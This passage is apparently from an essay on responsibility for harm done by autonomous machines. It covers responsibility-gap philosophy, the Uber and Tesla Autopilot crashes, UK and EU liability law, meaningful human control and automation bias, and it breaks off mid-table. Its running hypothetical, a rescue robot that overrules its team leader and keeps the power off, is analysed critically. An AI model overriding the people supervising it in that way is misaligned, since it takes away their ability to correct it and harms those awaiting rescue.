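If Vera can restore the power and decides not to, she shares responsibility for the delay. If she can't, it would be unfair to hold her responsible. The rescue service and the manufacturer are then responsible, because the service decided that the robot could overrule her and the manufacturer built it to do so. Nyholm's view allows for this. In one of his cases, a company monitors its cars and updates their software, and he considers the company's engineers largely responsible for how the cars drive, even with a customer inside.

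The engineers' ability to update the robot is weaker evidence of responsibility than Nyholm suggests, because they would use it after the patient had died, when it could give them control over future accidents but not this one. The engineers and the rescue service are connected to this death through their earlier decision to let the robot keep the power off.

If a bank fits its vault with a time lock that can't be opened at night and someone gets trapped inside, the bank can't use the lock as an excuse, because it chose that lock. Similarly, the rescue service can't use the robot's authority over Vera as an excuse, because it gave the robot that authority, although Vera can use it as an excuse because she had no choice in the matter.

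The comparison is less helpful when a robot learns. A time lock does only what the bank set it to do, whereas the robot had learned to respond differently to small rises in the gas reading. If it had also learned to lock doors, and nobody could stop it or update its software, the rescue service could reasonably say that it had never agreed to this. Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could arise when people lose control of a robot altogether.

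A robot that escapes human control in this way has power but no authority, because nobody gave it any. When a robot has genuine authority to override its supervisor, someone has always granted it, and others can question that person. How much that person is responsible for depends on how well they could foresee what the robot would do.

### Sharing responsibility among designers, employers and operators

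Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility when several people direct or can change a robot. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. By responsibility he means answerability, which a person has when others can reasonably ask them to explain and justify what they did. In his view, a person is answerable for harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

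Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he was driving carefully and could not stop in time. Refusing to say even that would wrong them further.

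With AI, many people are in the driver's position. Kiener describes a car whose software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. The car skids and crashes. Either different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash, and the engineer and the owner are both answerable for all of it. Kiener argues that each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people become involved. Someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, but someone who contributed only a little still has that duty.

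This is how responsibility could be shared after the rescue accident:

- The designers would have to explain why they let the software go on changing after they had tested it, and whether they had told the rescue service that steam could affect the sensor.
- The rescue service, as the employer, would have to explain why it let the robot overrule the team leader, and why it accepted a limit of ten minutes.
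- Vera, as the operator, would have to explain why she brought the robot into the building, and whether she had reported any earlier false alarms.

Kiener acknowledges that his view creates a dilemma, because making everyone answer is impractical but choosing only a few people is arbitrary and unjust. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* starts from the opposite assumption, that no one seems to be responsible, but it suggests a way to choose, which is to look first to people who had control at an earlier stage and expected to benefit personally. In the rescue accident, that would put the manufacturer ahead of Vera, since it designed the override and made money from selling the robot.

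Other recent replies also locate the problem in how people organise their work. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) blames fragmented institutions and calls for rules that make responsibility and liability traceable across everyone involved. Buddeberg (2026) draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued that people whose actions contribute to an unjust system share a duty to change it, even if none of them is to blame.

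These replies fit the rescue accident well, because the manufacturer and the rescue service each assumed that the other had thought about the ten minutes. But better organisation would not remove the whole problem, because an engineer who had designed, sold and operated the robot alone would still not have known what it had learned from three searches.

### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

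Some philosophers think existing moral practices are enough to deal with harm done by a machine. Daniel Tigard argued that people can hold its designers, programmers or users to account, or correct the machine so that it does better in future. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, published in November 2025, replied that debugging a faulty neural network does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe products in the first place. It also asked how penalties for designers could correspond to the harm their network caused, given how hard it is to tell what happens inside one.

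In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenged those who worry about such gaps to explain more clearly when they arise, and then why they would be bad. He is often listed with those who deny the gap, but Gogoshin counts him among the philosophers who accept that gaps exist and don't consider them a problem.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended a similar view by comparing autonomous weapons with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for a machine if its failure rate is as low as technically feasible and the risk to each person is as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci objected that this leaves it unclear who decides what counts as reasonable care. Nobody yet has as much experience with machines that change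 their own behaviour as engineers have with bridges. If engineers set the standard themselves, they may sincerely conclude that they did everything anyone could expect, while the public disagrees.

This objection applies to the rescue robot. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 may be the lowest technically possible, but that doesn't make ten minutes without power acceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on how long trapped patients can wait, which rescuers and doctors understand better than the engineers do.

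*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that two more precise concepts, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments, should replace it. The accident seems to involve both. The family can't find out who is responsible, and Vera, who was in the best position to judge the danger, had no control over the power. Publishing the investigators' findings might solve the first problem without affecting the second.

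Danaher (2022) argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option leaves an important moral claim unmet, and whoever decides may be haunted by the choice for years. People already cope by passing such choices to someone else, who then bears the burden. A machine could make the choice without anyone bearing that burden, but only if people accepted that no one was fully responsible for the result.

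Danaher's argument doesn't fit the power cut, which was a mistake about whether there was gas. It fits better if the robot has to choose between two patients who need help equally urgently. Even then, sparing Tomas the choice might hurt the family of the patient he leaves, who still want someone to tell them why. Tossing a coin would spare him the choice just as well, and it would not leave a responsibility gap, because the people who decided to use a coin could explain and defend that decision.

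### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, assumed for the sake of argument that advanced AI creates responsibility gaps, and argued that people in a suitable position can close them just by declaring that they take responsibility. After the accident, for example, the head of the rescue service might tell the family that the robot belonged to her service and that she will answer for what it did.

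The main objection is that saying "I am responsible" doesn't make it true. A stranger who said it to the family would not become responsible for the death. Kiener's later idea of answerability helps answer this objection. If the head of the service was already one of many people who owed the family an answer, her declaration builds on a responsibility she already had. It allows the family to hold her in particular answerable without unfairly singling her out.

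Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby also support voluntary responsibility in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023). They argue that medical AI creates responsibility gaps when nobody can inspect its workings, and that those involved should take on some responsibility even for things they are not strictly to blame for. This goes further than Nyholm's earlier paper, in which he saw little room for gaps in the use of current robots.

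If people are asked to accept responsibility only after an accident, they can refuse. The head of the service might be willing to answer for a broken window but not for a death. If she has to accept responsibility before the robot is first used, she doesn't yet know what she will have to answer for, so she has a reason to examine the settings while she can still change them.

Accepting responsibility in advance also partly answers Sparrow's worry that it is unfair to hold the officer responsible. Someone who knows the risk, is free to refuse and agrees to answer for the results can't complain much if others later ask for an explanation. But an officer under orders to use a weapon isn't free to refuse, and Vera wouldn't be either if she had to accept responsibility for the robot to keep her job.

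### What the gap argument would prove

Even if responsibility gaps exist, the argument that robots should not make decisions needs a further premise. Sparrow offers one for war, arguing that killing people when nobody can be responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin. He allows for occasional accidents but objects to weapons that would normally cause such deaths. When a rescue robot cuts the power by mistake, the patient isn't being treated with contempt, and the robot has the authority to cut power in order to protect people like him.

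A ban could also lead to more deaths, if the robot's override prevents more deaths from explosions than it causes by delaying rescues. And a ban might not close the responsibility gap. If the robot could only warn people about gas, Tomas would probably still put down the saw because of a reading he couldn't check. Sparrow noticed the same problem with fighter pilots who choose targets using information a computer has interpreted for them.

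At the other extreme, the argument might prove only that victims need compensation. Matthias pointed out that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) explains why doing nothing would be wrong. A falling drone differs from lightning because somebody chose to fly the drone and knew it might be dangerous.

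Compensation is necessary, but it isn't enough. An insurer could pay the patient's family within a month, and they still wouldn't know why he died. The council still couldn't question the people who chose the ten-minute limit, and the engineers would have no new reason to think about patients. A rich company may also find it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them. Matthias now sees this problem as central. The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

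The gap argument best supports requiring someone to accept responsibility before a robot gets authority over people. That person must be able to change the robot's settings or withdraw it, and must know how often it makes mistakes. They must also agree to explain its decisions to the people it harms and to the public. For the rescue robot, this should be the head of the service, and the manufacturer should be bound by contract to tell her the robot's error rate. If she had known to expect three mistaken power cuts a year, she would have had good reason to ask what happens to a trapped patient in ten minutes. She might then have reduced the limit to one minute or let Vera restore the power.

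Her acceptance would cover only the software version the engineers had tested. Matthias thought that useful machines would have to learn while they work. This may be true of lifts that serve a changing crowd, but a gas detector has much less need to learn during use. The manufacturer could collect data from each search, retrain the software in the laboratory, and test it again before sending out an update.

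The requirement would rule out some kinds of authority. If the robot could decide which patients to leave behind, using methods that nobody could describe in advance, the head of the service would not know what she was accepting responsibility for. If neither she nor anyone else with power over the robot can honestly accept that responsibility, the service should not let the robot make such decisions.

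## Who is blamed and who pays in practice

In most accidents involving automated machines, nobody has agreed beforehand to take responsibility for the harm. Investigators, journalists, prosecutors and juries decide afterwards who is responsible, and they do not always blame the person who had the most control.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for something they had little control over, while the technology keeps its reputation for reliability. The operator then protects the machine, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

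Elish drew this idea partly from the history of aviation. In the 1980s, admirers of cockpit automation presented it as a protection against pilot error. An expert quoted in a 1986 article on the Airbus A320 said it would protect everyone aboard from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Computers took over much of the flying, but pilots remained responsible for it. The US rule that makes the pilot in command the final authority has stayed the same for decades, and courts have consistently used it to decide who is liable.

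How regulators certify autopilots has a similar effect. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. Even if the handover goes wrong, the equipment has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

Elish's main aviation example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot could not work without them. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. When the angle of the wings became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The controls also gave neither pilot any sign that the other was doing the opposite.

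The causes listed by French investigators included the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports led with the pilots. A typical one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. But she objects to an explanation that leaves out the people who designed the controls and the training.

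Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the news coverage came almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the software error. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly soon after a widely reported accident. Her examples are famous accidents, so they show that moral crumple zones can form but not how often they do.

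### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data.

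| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
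| 1.2 | Software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, finds it can no longer steer around her, and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Car starts to slow down gradually and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification, it stopped using its record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it never identified her as crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Vasquez was supposed to step in during that second, but the car did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software could not brake hard enough to avoid Herzberg, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking.

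Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down about six seconds before the crash and looking up again about one second before it. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a second phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

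The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people supervising a machine stop paying close attention to it. Uber could have checked for this by reviewing the video from its cars, but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB counted Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak supervision of such tests.

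Of these parties, only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to Fortune. The company had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash had been inevitable once Uber put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road.

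Vasquez fits Elish's description only partly. She had several seconds when she could have prevented the death, and she was ignoring clear instructions. But Uber had made her the only safeguard in an emergency, in a job that people are known to do badly. Uber's later changes indicate how much had been outside her control. It put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and rewrote the software to store an object's earlier positions. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

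### The jury verdict against Tesla

The second case also involved a driver with a phone, but this time a company had to pay. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Autopilot was limiting the car to 45 mph, and McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

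*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out what the two sides agreed on. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't sound an alert about them or apply its emergency brakes. McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. He also accepted that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on.

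Other facts counted against Tesla. Its manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the company let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on this road. In the three months McGee had owned the car, the system recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for not paying attention. He would often pull over, put the car in park and then back in drive, and continue using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

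The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because it worked on roads it was not meant for, did too little to make drivers pay attention, and did not brake for obstacles outside the car's lane. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded before the trial that McGee might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot.

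In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla has to pay only its own share of the compensation, but it also has to pay punitive damages.

| | Jury's assessment of the harm | Amount Tesla must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
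| Total | $129 million | $242.6 million |

The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the figure for Benavides Leon's parents, and Tesla's motion gives the one for Angulo. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts due from Tesla. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, McGee, whose share of the harm comes to about $86 million. He was not a defendant, so the verdict ordered only Tesla to pay.

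Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence had "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns to limit punitive damages, argues that Florida law allows none here because Tesla met industry standards and a third party was mainly at fault. If the court agrees, Tesla would owe about $43 million.

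One verdict is a poor guide to how such cases usually end. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the jury in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot cleared Tesla in a suit brought by the driver, who had been drinking. Benavides was the first of these trials with a victim outside the car. Jurors may find it easier to hold a manufacturer partly responsible when the injured person had no part in the driving.

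After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, Tesla repeated its long-held position that the driver is responsible, saying that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm contrasts this with Google, which accepted some responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus that year. Accepting part of the blame was easier for Google because nobody was hurt and no customer was at the wheel.

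Both the Uber and the Tesla detected the people they were about to hit and left it to a distracted human to respond. These cases show who can be blamed when a machine does most of the driving and a person still has a duty to step in. Because neither car overruled anyone, the cases don't show what a court would do if a machine wrongly overruled someone who was paying attention.

### Experiments on blame

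Experiments can isolate the effect of a machine's authority. In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Kim and Hinds had people work with a robot that varied in how autonomous it was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and blame, and gave themselves and their co-workers less of both. When the robot explained its behaviour, people blamed their co-workers less, but they did not blame the robot less.

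Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Either a human drove and a machine could step in, or the reverse. If only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that legislators should set the safety standards instead.

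These findings suggest that the effect of a robot's authority on blame depends on how the robot fails. If a false gas reading leads the rescue robot to cut the power to Tomas's saw after he has correctly judged it safe to continue, people will probably blame the robot. If the robot misses a real leak and Vera misses it too, they will probably blame Vera more. A person who serves as a machine's backup is therefore likely to be blamed more than one the machine has wrongly overruled.

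Not all studies find people so lenient towards machines. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du found that people judged a crash more harshly if the automation had caused it than if the human had, and put more blame on the automation and its creators. Both findings can be true, because Liu and Du compared crashes with a single cause, while Awad and colleagues found leniency when both drivers had failed.

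People who read about an imaginary crash also know much less than a jury does. The jurors in Florida heard about the 23 strikeouts and the manual. They still gave the driver twice as much of the fault as the manufacturer, as Awad's results would predict, but the $200 million in punitive damages was not lenient to the manufacturer. It also matters whether people blame the robot or its maker, because the robot can't compensate anyone, even if blaming it may spare the people who worked beside it.

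### Shielding the user under British law

Legislators can decide before an accident happens who will be responsible. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. That person must still be fit to drive and is responsible for matters such as insurance.

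The Act also makes it an offence for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, and senior managers can be personally liable. Under an earlier law from 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to prove what went wrong in the software before they are paid.

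This directly addresses the moral crumple zone, but it would not have helped either driver described above. McGee had to watch the road while using Autopilot, so his car would not count as self-driving. Vasquez was supervising an experimental car that no regulator had authorised to drive without her. The Act does make it an offence to market a driver-assistance feature in a way that could make people think the car drives itself. That might keep some drivers from relying on the feature too much, but a driver using it would still be responsible for a crash.

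Handing control back to the user is another weak point. An authorised car may ask the user to take over, and the protection ends once the time allowed for taking over has passed. The Act requires the car to give enough warning and to deal safely with a user who does not respond. How well this protects users depends largely on how much warning regulators accept as enough, because someone who has been reading for an hour may need far longer to understand the traffic than to put their hands on the wheel.

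The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small trials of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, ordinary drivers do not yet have the Act's protection in December 2026.

### Compensation under the EU's new product liability rules

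The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products generally and explicitly includes software, so it would apply to the rescue robot.

Suppose the family of the patient who died during the mistaken power cut sues the manufacturer. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, once the family shows that its claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the family shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

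The manufacturer can't avoid liability just because the robot learned its response to small gas readings after it was sold. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. For compensation, this closes much of the gap that Matthias described. Manufacturers can still generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

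The directive would also divide liability differently from the Florida court. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can try to recover part of it from the third party. By the Florida jury's figures, a manufacturer would owe the victims $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million. The total would still be lower than the Florida verdict because the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

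Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies only to products put on the market after that date, so the previous directive, from 1985, will continue to cover robots sold earlier.

The new rules do not cover the rescue service, which bought the robot and let it overrule Vera. The family could sue the service only under national law, where they would usually have to prove the service was at fault. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier to prove when AI is involved, but abandoned it in 2025. If the family settled privately, as Herzberg's family did with Uber, the evidence could stay hidden from the public.

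These rules also do not protect the people who work beside robots from blame. The British Act shields only the users of authorised road vehicles, and the directive does not prevent an employer from disciplining a supervisor or a prosecutor from charging one. Even if the manufacturer fully compensated the patient's family, Vera could still lose her job over a power cut she had tried to reverse.

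## When human oversight should be kept, and what it needs to work

People often respond to the risks of machine decisions by putting a person in charge of the machine. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez for that reason, and Vera was supervising the rescue robot when it wrongly cut the power. The harm still happened in both cases, so a useful rule about oversight has to require more than a person's presence.

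### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats who wanted limits on autonomous weapons adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition based on a theory of free will. Under this theory, people control their actions if the process behind them responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them going outside to help an injured neighbour lacks this control, because even a very good reason doesn't change what they do. A brainwashed person also lacks it, because the reasons they act on are not really theirs.

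Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. That gives them two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the whole system, including the people and procedures around the machine, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

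The robot's decision to cut the power to Tomas's saw for ten minutes fails both conditions. Tracking requires the robot to behave differently when the facts are different, so it should have left the power on when there was no gas. But it was responding to a small rise in a sensor reading, which steam can also cause. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar fault in software that told wolves from huskies in photographs by the snow in the background.

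The rescuers had reason both to avoid an explosion and to free the patient quickly, but the robot's rule covered only the risk of explosion. Even with a perfect gas sensor, the robot would have kept the power off for ten minutes, whether the patient could survive for an hour or for only five minutes.

Tracing fails because the manufacturer and the rescue service each assumed that the other had considered the ten minutes, so nobody had both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn of a similar problem in armies, where programmers may know a weapon's limits but not feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate what the weapon can do.

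A robot can meet these conditions without obeying the person beside it. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, explains this with a rule suggested by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. They rank reasons by closeness to the action. Wanting to lock a door is a close reason, and not wanting a burglary is a more distant one. The machine acts on a close reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. If there really is gas, Tomas's wish to start the saw conflicts with his wish to stay alive, so a robot that blocks the saw may still be under meaningful human control.

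This rule could also excuse too much, because whoever ranks the reasons decides when to overrule Tomas. An employer could rank its own wish for speed above a worker's wish to rest. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system has to track normative reasons, which are considerations that really count in favour of an action, and that tracking the wrong kind is morally problematic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't follow the laws of war controls it and is guilty of the result. Their conditions therefore test who is in control, and people still have to judge separately whether the decision was right.

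### Decisions that people make in advance

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, propose a simpler rule: humans should make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as life, privacy and safety. Machines may carry out moral decisions that humans have already made.

Van Diggelen and colleagues test the rule on three naval weapons. When a guided torpedo hits its target, it carries out a decision people made before launching it. A mine programmed to explode when it detects a particular ship's sound is a harder case, because its makers described the target less exactly. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is harder still. They conclude that there is no clear boundary, and that experts have to judge whether a machine has any freedom in interpreting its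 instructions.

Their definition of a moral decision is also very broad. Even choosing a route can affect someone's safety, since a robot that takes the east staircase may delay Tomas's treatment of a patient in the corridor. If humans had to make every such decision, the robot would be almost useless. The rule is more workable if it depends on how well the people who instructed the robot could predict the results.

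Even simple instructions can have results that are hard to predict. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, built software that assigned patients in an imaginary pandemic to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. It gave patients 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. Before using it, health professionals chose whether to prioritize patients by age, profession, gender or family situation. Each priority added 0.25 points for patients who fitted it and subtracted 0.25 for the others. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, and those with at least 1.5 went to the ward.

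Suppose a professional gives priority to people under 60, medical workers and parents. A 40-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms gets 2.75 points and goes to intensive care. A retired 70-year-old without children who has severe symptoms gets 2.25 and goes to the ward. Together, the priorities send the less ill patient to intensive care, though each one sounds like a way to choose between equally ill patients. The professional who set them in advance may never have intended this result. Before a robot uses such a rule, the people who wrote it should test it on a range of invented patients.

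Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that deciding in advance gives people more time to think but less information about the situation. They recommend deciding as much as possible in advance and letting people adjust the plan later. For example, a commander might forbid a surveillance drone to fly low over civilians beforehand, and an operator might take over if the drone finds civilians where nobody expected them.

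### Following a robot that has already failed

To adjust the plan, people need to notice when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them less likely to notice.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them what the study was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", secretly controlled by a researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. While the volunteer read an article, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked door the volunteer had entered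 through.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it make mistakes. In smaller follow-up tests, some volunteers followed it even after a researcher had told them it was broken, and some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself.

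The participants may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust, such as realising that the fire was fake or thinking that the experiment required it. In the main experiment, the robot also pointed to a real exit, so following it was not obviously a mistake. The dark-room test is better evidence of overtrust, but few people took part in it.

Later research suggests that people don't trust robots unconditionally. In a simulated evacuation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed a crowd when it ran towards a different exit from the robot's. But Alan Wagner, who worked on both studies, still held in his talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) that people tend to overtrust robots in emergencies. If people follow whoever seems to know the way, whether a robot or a crowd, a rescue team can't count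 on its members to correct the robot.

Recent studies have found that people also over-rely on AI advice outside emergencies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries from scans, reported in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance. The effect of effort is easier to fix, because designers can make rejecting a suggestion as quick as accepting it.

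### Sharing triage decisions with a machine

Van der Waa and colleagues had seven health professionals try three ways of working with their triage software. In the first, the software gave advice and the professional decided. In the second, it handled routine patients and left the difficult moral choices to the professional, who could change this division of work. In the third, it made every decision using the priorities the professional had set earlier, and the professional could only watch.

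Most of the professionals preferred the advice-only arrangement, in which they formally made every decision and had the strongest sense of control. But many changed their decisions when the software disagreed with them, deferring to a source they had misunderstood. One assumed that the software represented what other doctors would do, and that "all those other doctors probably know best", but its advice came from ten people who were not experts.

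When the work was divided, most participants found it hard to keep track of all the patients. The software's decisions also affected theirs, since it might fill the last intensive-care bed. When the software made all the decisions, none of the participants felt in control, although it was applying their own priorities. They did not feel responsible for its decisions either.

The professionals rarely read the software's explanations because they were short of time. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Yet they later said the explanations were useful, so asking people whether they find explanations useful is a poor way to predict whether they will use them.

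Seven people are too few to show how common these reactions are, and everyone tried the arrangements in the same order. The study also measured how much control people felt they had, which can differ from how much they actually had. It still shows that people can satisfy van Diggelen's rule by setting priorities beforehand, yet feel so little responsibility for the results that they stop watching for mistakes.

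### When a human final say helps

Even attentive overseers can make outcomes worse by rejecting good decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

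| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
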